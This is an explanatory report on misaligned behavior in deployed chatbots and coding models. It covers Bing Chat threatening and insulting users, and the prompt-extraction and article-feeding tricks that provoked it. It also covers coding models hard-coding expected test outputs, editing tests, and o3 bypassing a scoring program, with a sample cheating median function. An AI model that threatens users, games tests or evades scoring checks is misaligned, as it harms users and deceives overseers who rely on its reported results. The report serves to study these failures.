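# Misaligned behavior of production language models in ordinary use

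## What misaligned behavior in ordinary use means and how its spread is measured

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies build chatbots and coding assistants on these models, and some of these products have behaved in ways that the companies did not want. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered them in April 2025, and xAI's Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. Coding models have faked passing test results, and reasoning models have described actions they never took.

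Misaligned behavior is behavior that goes against what the developer or user wanted and can't be explained by lack of ability alone. In ordinary use, people or programs use a released model without trying to make it misbehave. When misaligned behavior occurs, investigators usually want to know which part of the product caused it and how widespread it was across conversations. Finding out requires an understanding of how these products work and some simple arithmetic about rates.

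### The layers of a deployed chatbot

Developers start with pre-training, in which they run a huge amount of text through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model contains a lot of information but mostly continues whatever text it is given.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system gives each one a score, called a reward signal, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals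 at once, covering things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

Some reward signals come from human preferences and others from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. Both are indirect measures of quality. A thumbs-up, for example, shows that somebody liked an answer, but the answer may still be bad. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

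Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it in full, but outsiders usually cannot, which matters a good deal for deciding what counts as misbehavior.

The model is one component of the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The operator of such a system places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. Surrounding software passes the model's requests to tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and returns the results. An agent is a model that works toward a goal by repeatedly using tools in this way, often over many steps with little supervision.

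A failure can start in any of these layers and be fixed in a different one. In its account of the April 2025 flattery, OpenAI said that a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was probably part of the cause, but the company first responded by changing the system prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults in its coding agent during March and April 2026 that looked to users like Claude getting worse. None of them came from training. Anthropic had lowered the model's default amount of reasoning, a caching bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, and a new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies.

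### Error, misuse and staged tests

The usual way of separating misalignment from incompetence goes back at least to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex. Informally, a system is misaligned if it is "capable" of a task we want done but "chooses" not to do it (the scare quotes are in the original). For example, when the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was able to write otherwise. The gap in quality persisted when the prompt also told the model to write correct code, and it grew with model size. This behavior doesn't require malice, since a model trained to continue text in kind will tend to continue buggy code with more buggy code.

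Applying this test to a live product requires evidence that the model could have done better. In the Codex case, that evidence was its performance on clean prompts, but it can also come from the chain of thought. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic, counts a "fabricated fact" only when the model presents something as true although its chain of thought indicates that it is not. A model that gives a wrong date because it learned a wrong date has therefore made an error. If its chain of thought indicates that it could not find the date and it then confidently gives one, that is misaligned behavior. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion works only as long as the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

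*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates kinds of AI harm by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, while in a mistake it doesn't know that harm will follow. Structural risks are harms that arise from many parties interacting, with no single one at fault. The paper defines "knowingly" very broadly, to include learned "instinctive" biases. Habitual flattery is a good example. A narrower definition would probably exclude most cases from ordinary use, since few of them involve anything like a plan.

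The areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues point out. The ChatGPT study tracks 20 categories of misbehavior, divided into disallowed content and misaligned actions, and disallowed content includes both misuse and failures in ordinary use. Helping with a crime on request is mostly misuse, because the user got what they asked for. Reinforcing someone's delusional beliefs is a failure in ordinary use, because a person with delusions is not attacking the model.

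Researchers construct scenarios to test whether a model will deceive or cheat. These staged tests are decent evidence of what a model can do, but poor evidence of how often it does it in ordinary use, because the prompts are deliberately unusual and models can often tell a test from real work. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify them. It labeled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations, apparently because of cues such as exam-style questions. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so a failure rate from a staged scenario can't be applied to the public product.

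Some cases are borderline under any definition. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. It defines misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back, which is broader than the definition above. This includes faulty code (17.82% of the 16,118 episodes found), much of which is plain error, and misread requests (26.95%). In 44.10% of the misread requests, the developer had left an important gap in the instructions. One agent, asked for pagination, built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages, and it seems harsh to call that misaligned. Violating an explicit constraint (38.33%) and misreporting the state of the work (22.58%) are much closer to the core of the concept, though an agent can also break a rule because it lost track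 of it.

Anthropic's caching bug is a borderline case for another reason. The agent became forgetful and repetitive, which users did not want, but this was a malfunction because the software had discarded the agent's record of why it was doing things. The same behavior would be harder to excuse if the agent had still had the full record.

### Diffuse and concentrated failures

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses the word "slice" for a part of a dataset on which a model may perform poorly, and warns that overall performance may not reflect performance on smaller slices. The same idea applies to chatbot traffic, where a slice is a set of conversations that share some feature, such as being very long or using a particular personality setting.

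A failure is diffuse if it occurs at a similar rate across most slices of traffic, and concentrated if its rate is many times higher in one slice than elsewhere. The feature that distinguishes that slice is the failure's trigger.

One must be able to identify the feature without looking at the failures. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of image classifiers, notes that a random collection of misclassified images has a high error rate but is unlikely to form a coherent group. Similarly, one could group all the failed conversations and report a failure rate of 100%, but would learn nothing from it. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) accordingly looks for slices, or groups, that are as coherent as possible and whose average error exceeds the whole population's by a set margin. For rare failures, a ratio is more useful than a margin, because a rise from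 0.001% to 0.1% is a hundredfold increase but only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Let w be a slice's share of all conversations, a the failure rate inside the slice and b the failure rate outside it. The overall rate r is the weighted average:

r = w·a + (1 − w)·b

The first term is the contribution of the slice, so the slice's share of all failures, s, is

s = w·a / r

and the remaining share is 1 − s = (1 − w)·b / r. Solving these for the two rates gives a = s·r/w and b = (1 − s)·r/(1 − w). Dividing one by the other gives the rate ratio:

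a/b = [s/w] / [(1 − s)/(1 − w)]

The overall rate r cancels out, so a feature's share of traffic and its share of failures are enough to compute the ratio. A company may disclose those two shares without disclosing how common the failure is.

In a hypothetical set of one million conversations, one slice makes up 1% of them and has a failure rate of 10%, while the rest have a failure rate of 0.1%.

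| | Conversations | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the slice | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Outside the slice | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 1,990 | about 0.2% |

Half of all failures fall in 1% of the traffic, where the failure rate is 100 times the rate elsewhere. A product that failed uniformly in 0.2% of conversations would produce 2,000 failures per million, and nobody could tell the two products apart from the overall rate alone.

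The ratio depends on drawing the slice correctly. Suppose an analyst knows only roughly what the trigger is and picks a slice that covers 10% of traffic, including the true 1%. That slice contains 1,090 failures in 100,000 conversations, a rate of 1.09%, and the ratio drops from 100 to about 11. A low ratio can therefore mean that the failure is diffuse or that nobody has found the trigger yet. No sharp boundary separates diffuse failures from concentrated ones. A failure with a ratio of 1.5 is diffuse for practical purposes and one with a ratio of 100 is plainly concentrated, but for values in between it is better to report the ratio than to choose a label.

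The failure rate can also be measured for single queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behavior in question. Averaging these probabilities over all traffic gives the overall rate r. An average of 0.2% could mean that every query has a 0.2% chance of failure, or that one query in 500 fails every time. Regenerating a failed response many times helps to distinguish these cases, because the failure will almost always disappear in the first and recur in the second. Jones and colleagues observe that risk is often concentrated in the queries with the largest probabilities. Much of their evidence comes from attempts to extract dangerous information, so it is unclear how far this holds for everyday conversations.

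### What an average rate leaves out

If a failure is diffuse, the average failure rate fairly describes what any user should expect. In the invented example, it describes no user's experience. Over ten conversations, a user whose conversations all fall in the slice has a 65% chance of at least one failure, while a user who never enters it has a chance of about 1%.

Testing can miss the slice too. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from this traffic would contain about two failures on average, one of them from the slice, and would have a 37% chance of containing none from the slice. Testers who write their own prompts and never include the trigger would measure a failure rate of 0.1% and miss the problem, however many prompts they wrote. Larger samples help, but they can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues, who worked with about 1.3 million conversations, note that a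 failure occurring once in 10 million is unlikely to turn up in a sample of a million.

Spread over time differs from spread over inputs, because a bad update can affect every kind of conversation but last only four days. Rates also vary between updates. In the ChatGPT data, the median variation within a single model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the reverse was true for the most variable categories. Changes to the system prompt during a deployment may explain some of this variation. The mix of failures can also change. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment became less frequent overall during their study period, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of what remained.

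A failure can be concentrated in one slice of conversations and still be unpredictable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits model error into bias, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance, which is randomness in behavior and outcome. If a model fails in 10% of the conversations in one slice, the failure is concentrated, but the model will probably behave well in any single conversation in that slice.

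Severity also needs to be measured, because a count of failures gives a deleted database the same weight as a needless question. In the coding sessions, 90.50% of episodes made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the model's severity labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

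Finally, a change can apply to every conversation but affect behavior in only a few. A line in the system prompt precedes everything a user types, but it may alter the reply only when a certain subject comes up. Anthropic released its caching change as a general efficiency measure, but it caused problems only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Several narrow faults can also look like one widespread problem. Anthropic's three faults affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, and their combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company began investigating in early March 2026, but at first it had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback and could not reproduce the problems in its own use or tests.

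## Bing Chat's hostility in February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, Bing Chat, that could run web searches and discuss the results. It used an OpenAI model that Microsoft called more powerful than ChatGPT and "customised specifically for search", according to Silicon Republic. Microsoft opened a preview to selected testers in over 169 countries, and millions of others joined a waiting list. Within about a week, testers were posting screenshots in which the chatbot insulted people, accused them of bad intentions or threatened them.

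Nearly all of the public evidence consists of those screenshots, a few journalists' accounts and some short statements from Microsoft. It shows that Bing Chat could become hostile without an attack or a long conversation, but not how often it did.

### From the preview to the caps

*Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the highlights of one of the first exchanges to spread widely. A tester asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and the chatbot replied that the film had not come out yet because its release date was December 16, 2022. It then correctly gave the current date as February 12, 2023. When the tester pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot claimed that the year was 2022 and suggested that the tester's phone might have a virus. The tester kept objecting, and the chatbot eventually wrote, "You have not been a good user." It then told the tester to apologize, change the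 subject or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

Bing Chat threatened Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, around February 14. Some days earlier he had extracted the chatbot's system prompt by posing as an OpenAI developer and posted it on Twitter. The prompt contained the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose the codename. When von Hagen later asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, it searched for his name, found his tweets about its rules and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

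Microsoft first addressed the problem on February 15 in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, acknowledging that long sessions could produce answers outside the chatbot's "designed tone". The next day the *New York Times* published an account by its columnist Kevin Roose of a two-hour conversation with the chatbot. According to Fortune (2023), the transcript opens with a harmless exchange about whether the chatbot would like to see images. Roose then asked whether it had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the repressed part of a person. During the conversation the chatbot gave its codename, said it wanted to be human, declared that it loved Roose and told him that his spouse did not love him. Another Fortune article (2023) describes its manner as cordial at first and then mistrustful, before the declarations of love.

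On February 17, Microsoft announced in another post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series that it was limiting conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Around the same time, the chatbot began refusing questions about itself, saying it preferred not to continue the conversation.

Testers disliked the caps, and Microsoft soon raised them. The following week, the company announced limits of 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The limits reached 10 and 120 on March 8, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023), and 20 and 200 by the end of that month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

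Microsoft had received a similar complaint before it launched Bing Chat. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a thread on Microsoft's support forum from November 23, 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote that a chatbot called Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they closely resembled those from February.

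Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, said that Sydney had run for a year in several markets without any complaints of this kind. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that he later conceded his team's analysis seemed to have missed some. Another user had written on the forum that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely.

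### How much provocation it took

Ordinary use excludes deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, so whether each case counts depends on what the tester did before Bing Chat became hostile.

Some users did nothing to provoke the chatbot. One tester asked whether it remembered their previous conversation. It said it did and offered to recall it, but displayed an empty box. When the tester pointed this out, the chatbot lamented its lost memories at length, and it became more distraught as the tester asked how it felt. The chatbot expressed distress rather than hostility, but Microsoft can't have wanted this either. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) mentions another case, in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" after a person who had been questioning it identified themselves as a journalist.

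The provocation in the Avatar exchange was mild. The tester contradicted the chatbot repeatedly and rather bluntly, but was right about the year and at one point offered to explain. Gupta's comparison with another robot was about as mild. Both exchanges count as ordinary use, because a search product has to handle users who say it is wrong.

Von Hagen's case is harder to classify as ordinary use. His earlier extraction of the system prompt was an attack, but his later question was mostly curiosity. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) says that he asked it after joking with friends about what AIs thought of them. However, the version of the question that Willison prints also asked whether protecting the chatbot's rules from him was more important than not harming him. The most quoted line of the reply, "My rules are more important than not harming you",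 repeats almost the same wording. He had not asked the chatbot to call him a threat or to warn him about the authorities. Time quotes a differently worded reply that also calls him a threat, so the hostility was not limited to one sample.

Other testers provoked the chatbot on purpose. A Reddit user called mirobin published instructions for asking the chatbot whether it was vulnerable to prompt injection (an attack that slips new instructions into a model's input), waiting for it to deny this, and then having it read an article describing such an attack on itself. The chatbot would become very hostile and eventually end the chat. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, told it to pretend it was Sydney and that its rules did not apply, and then describe how it would take revenge on von Hagen. It wrote several paragraphs but deleted them before he could take a screenshot.

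Roose's conversation also belongs mostly in this group, since asking about a shadow self is likely to elicit dark material. But a declaration of love to a user who asked for something else is still a product failure.

The exchanges with enough detail to count messages show how early the tone could change.

| Conversation | Provocation | User message that drew the first hostile or distressed reply |
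|---|---|---|
| Lost memories | None | 3rd quoted |
| Avatar showtimes | Mild | 8th quoted |
| Von Hagen's question | Mild | Probably the 1st |
| mirobin's article | Deliberate | As early as the 2nd |
| Thompson's revenge scenario | Deliberate | 6th quoted |

The Avatar figure is a minimum because Willison quotes only highlights. The rebuke about not being a good user came two quoted messages later. The reply to von Hagen begins with "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction the leaked prompt allows only at the start of a conversation, so his question was probably the first message.

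### Session length as an explanation

In its first-week post, Microsoft attributed the problem to "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". It said that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes tried to reflect the tone of the person asking. The company added that the second problem took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it. Jordi Ribas, the vice president responsible for search, repeated the point about confusion the following week.

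This plausibly happened because the software sends the model the earlier questions and answers again at each turn, so the model's own replies become part of the text it continues. Once the chatbot had insisted that the year was 2022 and complained about the tester, its next reply had to continue an argument. It then wrote "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot" in three quoted replies in a row. Willison suggested another explanation, that in a long conversation the original rules might drop out of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

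Neither mechanism can explain von Hagen's threat if it came in reply to his first message. There would have been no earlier argument to continue, and the rules were still in the context window, because the reply recited several of them. These included a rule from the leaked prompt, unrelated to his question, against writing creative content for influential politicians. The lament about lost memories also began far too early for a long session to be the cause.

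Mirroring is a slightly better explanation. In the Avatar exchange, the tester wrote "trust me on this one", and the chatbot replied with the same phrase before telling the tester to stop arguing. But its replies soon became much more hostile than the tester's messages, and von Hagen had opened his conversation with a cheerful greeting. As a general explanation, mirroring also places too much responsibility on the user.

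The company's usage figures suggest that somewhere between 1% and 10% of conversations had 15 or more questions. A spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, and the post announcing the caps said that about 1% had 50 or more. These figures count messages rather than questions, and messages may include the chatbot's replies. If they do, 15 questions correspond to about 30 messages, which is still between 15 and 50.

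Comparing the rates of hostility in long and shorter sessions also requires knowing what share of the hostile conversations were those long sessions, which Microsoft never published. If half of them were, hostility was between 9 and 99 times as common in long sessions as in shorter ones. If long sessions made up 10% of all conversations and 10% of the hostile ones, hostility was equally common in both.

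Even a high ratio would not prove that length confuses the model. If every reply had the same small chance of being hostile, 25-turn conversations would contain hostility about five times as often as 5-turn ones, simply because they have more replies. A test for an effect of length would compare how often the fifth reply is hostile with how often the twentieth is, ideally for similar users and topics. Strange replies may also make conversations longer. Thompson kept going for about two hours because he found them gripping, and other users surely did the same.

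The caps are a weak test of whether long conversations caused the hostility. A limit of five turns would have ended the Avatar exchange before it turned hostile and stopped Thompson one message before his revenge scenario, but it would not have prevented the threat against von Hagen. Microsoft also introduced the limit at about the same time as it began making the chatbot refuse to discuss itself, so any improvement could have come from either change. It then revised the system prompt before raising the limits, so testers were using a changed product when they could hold 20-turn conversations again. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* quotes Parakhin as saying that a new version, "Prompt v96", would change the tone of voice and was a prerequisite for allowing more turns.

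### Search results about the chatbot itself

A better explanation for some of the short exchanges is that the chatbot had just retrieved web pages about itself. When it ran a search, the results became part of the model's input, along with the system prompt and the user's message. A search for von Hagen's name returned pages saying that he had exposed the chatbot's secret rules. The system prompt described those rules as confidential and permanent, so the model's input contained both an instruction to keep them secret and the name of someone who had revealed them.

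Other exchanges fit this pattern. In mirobin's recipe, the *Ars Technica* article about prompt injection set off the hostility. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) includes in its timeline a February 14 story from the same publication, headlined "AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article". When AFP asked the chatbot about a report on its wild claims, it called the report a "smear campaign against me and Microsoft", according to Eagle News' *Users say Microsoft’s Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy*. Given a link to Willison's own post, the chatbot said that he had invented the conversations for entertainment. News coverage may have made the problem worse for a while by giving the chatbot more pages about its behavior to find.

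However, such results were not enough to cause hostility on their own. Thompson asked the chatbot what it knew about von Hagen, and it found that he had tweeted its rules. When Thompson asked whether this bothered it, the chatbot said no and praised von Hagen's "curiosity and enthusiasm for Bing Chat". It said he seemed friendly and that it would not retaliate even if he harmed it. It had found much the same facts as in von Hagen's own conversation, but Thompson was asking about a third person, whereas von Hagen had introduced himself as the person in the search results and raised the possibility of harm. After about an hour of restarts, mirobin also avoided a hostile reaction by warning the chatbot in advance that the article might be upsetting and asking it to check the source first. It then called the article disturbing, but asked questions about it instead of attacking the user.

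Thompson found that a search usually made the chatbot drop the Sydney persona and return to being a bland search assistant, apparently because its latest answer strongly influenced the next one. Since searching did not generally make it more hostile, the likely trigger in von Hagen's case was a combination of web pages describing an attack on the chatbot, a user who appeared to be the attacker, and a question about whether its rules or his safety mattered more. This explanation rests on a handful of exchanges, and Microsoft could have updated the product between any two of them. Thompson reported that reusing other people's prompts never seemed to reproduce their results, and suggested such updates as one possible reason.

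### Accounts of the cause

A trigger explains when the chatbot became hostile, but not why it could respond that way when ChatGPT hardly ever did. Microsoft has never published a full description of how it trained the chatbot, so outsiders had to infer the reason from its behavior.

Many suspected that Microsoft had released a new and probably larger model with too little post-training. Willison observed that Microsoft was using written rules in the leaked prompt to try to achieve much of what OpenAI had achieved for ChatGPT by training it on human feedback. ChatGPT had been public since the end of November, and no comparable set of screenshots had appeared. People familiar with the two companies' relationship later said that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 about rushing to release the technology without more training. Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4, so it differed from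 ChatGPT in both its underlying model and its post-training, and comparing the two products can't separate those effects. Still, the reported warning is the closest thing to inside evidence, and it favors insufficient training as the explanation.

Another explanation, from a Twitter user known as janus, is that a model trained on the internet contains many characters and can settle into one of them. Thompson, who quoted janus, thought the hostile replies sounded like an underappreciated overachiever who constantly feels disrespected. Users who had never met got similar replies, which supports this theory. The chatbot said that Gupta was "either foolish or hopeless" and later "either delusional or paranoid", and that the Avatar tester was "wrong, confused, and rude". But Thompson had spent hours coaxing the persona out, and he said he did not know whether the theory was true. The theory is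 also compatible with weak post-training, because post-training is partly meant to make a model play one character reliably. The two explanations differ mainly in whether the hostile character came from pre-training or from dialogue examples that Microsoft may have used later.

The system prompt is a third possible cause. Several people extracted essentially the same text by different methods, and Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine, though the leaked copies may have been incomplete. Willison half-seriously blamed an instruction that responses be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Another phrase from the prompt, "confidential and permanent", appears in both hostile and calm replies, so the prompt may have given the chatbot a subject to be defensive about without causing the defensiveness. Microsoft used a new prompt to change the tone, which suggests that it considered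 the prompt part of the problem. But the leaked text contains no instruction to insult or threaten users, and it includes an instruction to avoid being controversial.

The Indian complaint could help to decide between these accounts if Microsoft had said which model wrote the replies. The company described Sydney as a codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it began testing in India in late 2020. If Gupta was talking to one of those earlier models, similar hostility from two different models would suggest a shared cause, such as Microsoft's dialogue data or prompt. If Microsoft had already switched to OpenAI's new model by November 2022, the complaint adds little beyond an earlier date. Microsoft also did not disclose what other feedback it had collected in India.

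Insufficient post-training seems the most likely main cause of the hostility, with the prompt and the search results giving the model something to be hostile about. This judgment is based on indirect evidence, and a description of the training data could show that it is wrong.

### How far the hostility spread

The hostility was probably concentrated in arguments about whether the chatbot was right, conversations about its rules or feelings, and searches that returned pages about it, since the known examples cluster there. Most people who use a search engine do none of these things. Microsoft said that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns, and nobody has produced a comparable collection of hostile replies to plain requests for recipes or opening hours. The Avatar exchange began with a plain request, but the chatbot became hostile only after it made a factual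 error and the user disputed it. Factual errors were common in Bing Chat, so such disputes may have been more common than Microsoft's statements about unusually long sessions implied.

Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate how often Bing Chat was hostile. The screenshots don't show how many conversations were hostile or how many there were in total, and people mostly shared the dramatic ones. Some reports also omit what the user wrote before the chatbot became hostile. For example, the chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, expose and ruin him, and then deleted the messages. Time describes his screen recording of the threat but not what he had written beforehand. Deletion also makes hostile conversations harder to count, because users who weren't recording had no evidence of the deleted messages.

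Microsoft published only one figure on quality, that 71% of testers' feedback on the AI-powered answers was a thumbs-up, and it is of little use for estimating how often the chatbot was hostile. The feedback covered all kinds of answers, so the negative votes could have been about wrong sports scores as easily as about insults. A tester who found a hostile reply funny might also have given it a thumbs-up. Microsoft had the conversation logs and could have estimated the rate of hostility by conversation length, topic and search result, but it released no such analysis.

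### Long conversations since 2023

Bing Chat's hostility is in the past, but assistants are still less reliable in long conversations. The failures that get the most attention now involve giving in to users rather than fighting with them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a person first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how long conversations were when it began.

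There is better data on ordinary tasks. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), gave 15 models the same tasks both with full instructions at the start and with the details revealed over several turns. Average performance was 39% lower when the details came gradually. The models often guessed at missing information early on and kept to their guesses when later messages contradicted them, which is how the Avatar conversation went wrong before the insults started. Simulated users supplied the messages, so the 39% can't be read as a failure rate for real conversations. Performance also dropped in conversations of only two turns, which suggests that an early wrong guess can cause much of the drop even in a short conversation.

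## Coding models that write code to pass the tests only

In February 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sometimes wrote code that returned the answers its tests expected instead of solving the problem. Several groups have since studied this kind of cheating by giving a model the same programming task many times and inspecting the code it writes. This makes it easier to count than Bing Chat's hostility, which outsiders could only collect screenshots of. The groups' figures come from experiments, so they don't measure how often models cheat in real coding sessions.

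### A function that passes three tests

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that finds the median of a list: the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The project contains three tests that the model can read:

```
median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
median([5]) == 5
median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

This function passes all of them:

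```
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if numbers == [5]:
        return 5
    return 2.5
```

The function doesn't calculate anything. A hidden test, which the model has no access to while it works, reveals this by using a new list. For `median([10, 20, 30])`, the function returns 2.5, but the right answer is 20.

Special-casing can be harder to spot than this. The model might write code that sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is correct for odd lengths, and then add a line that returns 2.5 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]`. This code passes the hidden test above and fails only on other lists of even length. A hidden test therefore catches special-casing only if it covers the part that the model skipped. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that a language model that read the code and judged whether it cheated was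 highly effective in clear cases. Adding hidden tests improved detection only minimally, perhaps because they didn't cover the parts that models skipped.

Anthropic has used "special-casing" in two senses. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, the term covers both solutions that directly output the expected values and solutions that are not general enough. The Claude 4 system card, in a passage quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), calls the first kind "hard-coding" and uses "special-casing" only for the second.

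### Why training rewards the shortcut

If the reinforcement learning reward depends only on the three tests above, the fake median function gets the same reward as a correct one, and training makes similar code more likely.

The difficulty of the task matters a lot. Let q be the share of attempts in which the model takes a shortcut, and assume that shortcuts always pass. Let h be the chance that an honest attempt passes. The share of rewarded attempts that are shortcuts is then

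q / (q + (1 − q)·h)

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of attempts, and shortcuts always pass the tests. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, shortcuts make up about 1.1% of the rewarded attempts, so training hardly favors them. If honest attempts pass only 1% of the time, shortcuts make up about half. If a test is wrong and no honest solution can pass, every rewarded attempt is a shortcut. After the update, the model takes shortcuts more often on such tasks, which raises their share of rewarded attempts again in the next round.

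These numbers are invented and real training is messier, but the formula shows why a few broken or very hard tasks in a training set can teach a model to cheat. It doesn't show what the model learns from them. The model could learn to add a special case when a test keeps failing, or to do whatever the scoring program rewards. Both habits earn the same reward during training, but the second could cause problems in many more situations after release.

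### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic described the problem in the model's system card, a document that developers publish with a new model to report its test results and known faults. It said the model "occasionally" resorted to special-casing when working as a coding agent. This usually meant returning the expected test values directly, but sometimes the model changed the tests to match its own output.

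The model typically tried several general solutions first, running the tests and debugging its code when they failed. After repeated failures, it sometimes added special cases for the tests that still didn't pass. This happened particularly when the model couldn't find a complete solution, when tests had conflicting requirements, or when unusual inputs didn't fit a general approach. The model often labeled the special case in a comment, so the behavior wasn't always hidden, but a user who read only the test results would still have been misled.

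Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. People who tried the model before release had not noticed it. The company said this was because it was infrequent in normal use and appeared mostly after multiple attempts in agentic programming. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic then made changes to training that it called partial mitigations. It said they had significantly reduced how often the behavior occurred in typical use, but it published no rates from before or after the changes.

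It also advised developers to add a system prompt asking for general solutions, and to watch for many rounds of editing and testing on one file, comments that mention specific tests, and unexpected changes to test files.

Another part of the card provides some evidence that the behavior was concentrated. Anthropic used classifiers to look for several kinds of concerning reasoning, including reward hacking, in the model's chain of thought on 9,833 varied prompts, some synthetic and some written by people. The classifiers found no reward hacking. If they had caught every case, the rate on such prompts would likely be below about 0.03%. But the prompts were not a sample of customer traffic, and a search of the chain of thought could miss a lot of cheating, even if the problem was in fact narrow. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave the model multiple-choice questions with grading code that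 revealed an answer. When this clue changed the model's choice, the written reasoning never mentioned the clue as the cause.

### METR's tests of o3

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also cheated, in more elaborate ways. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. The scoring program compared the output with a precalculated correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the running program for that answer, returned it, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time, so the result looked correct and almost infinitely fast.

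METR found that an earlier version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks, it hacked more than 43 times as often, in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run. METR saw similar results with the released version.

METR emphasized one difference, which was that the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench tasks. This made the function easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea of bypassing it. However, the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different surrounding software, so the ratio of 43 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of seeing the scoring function.

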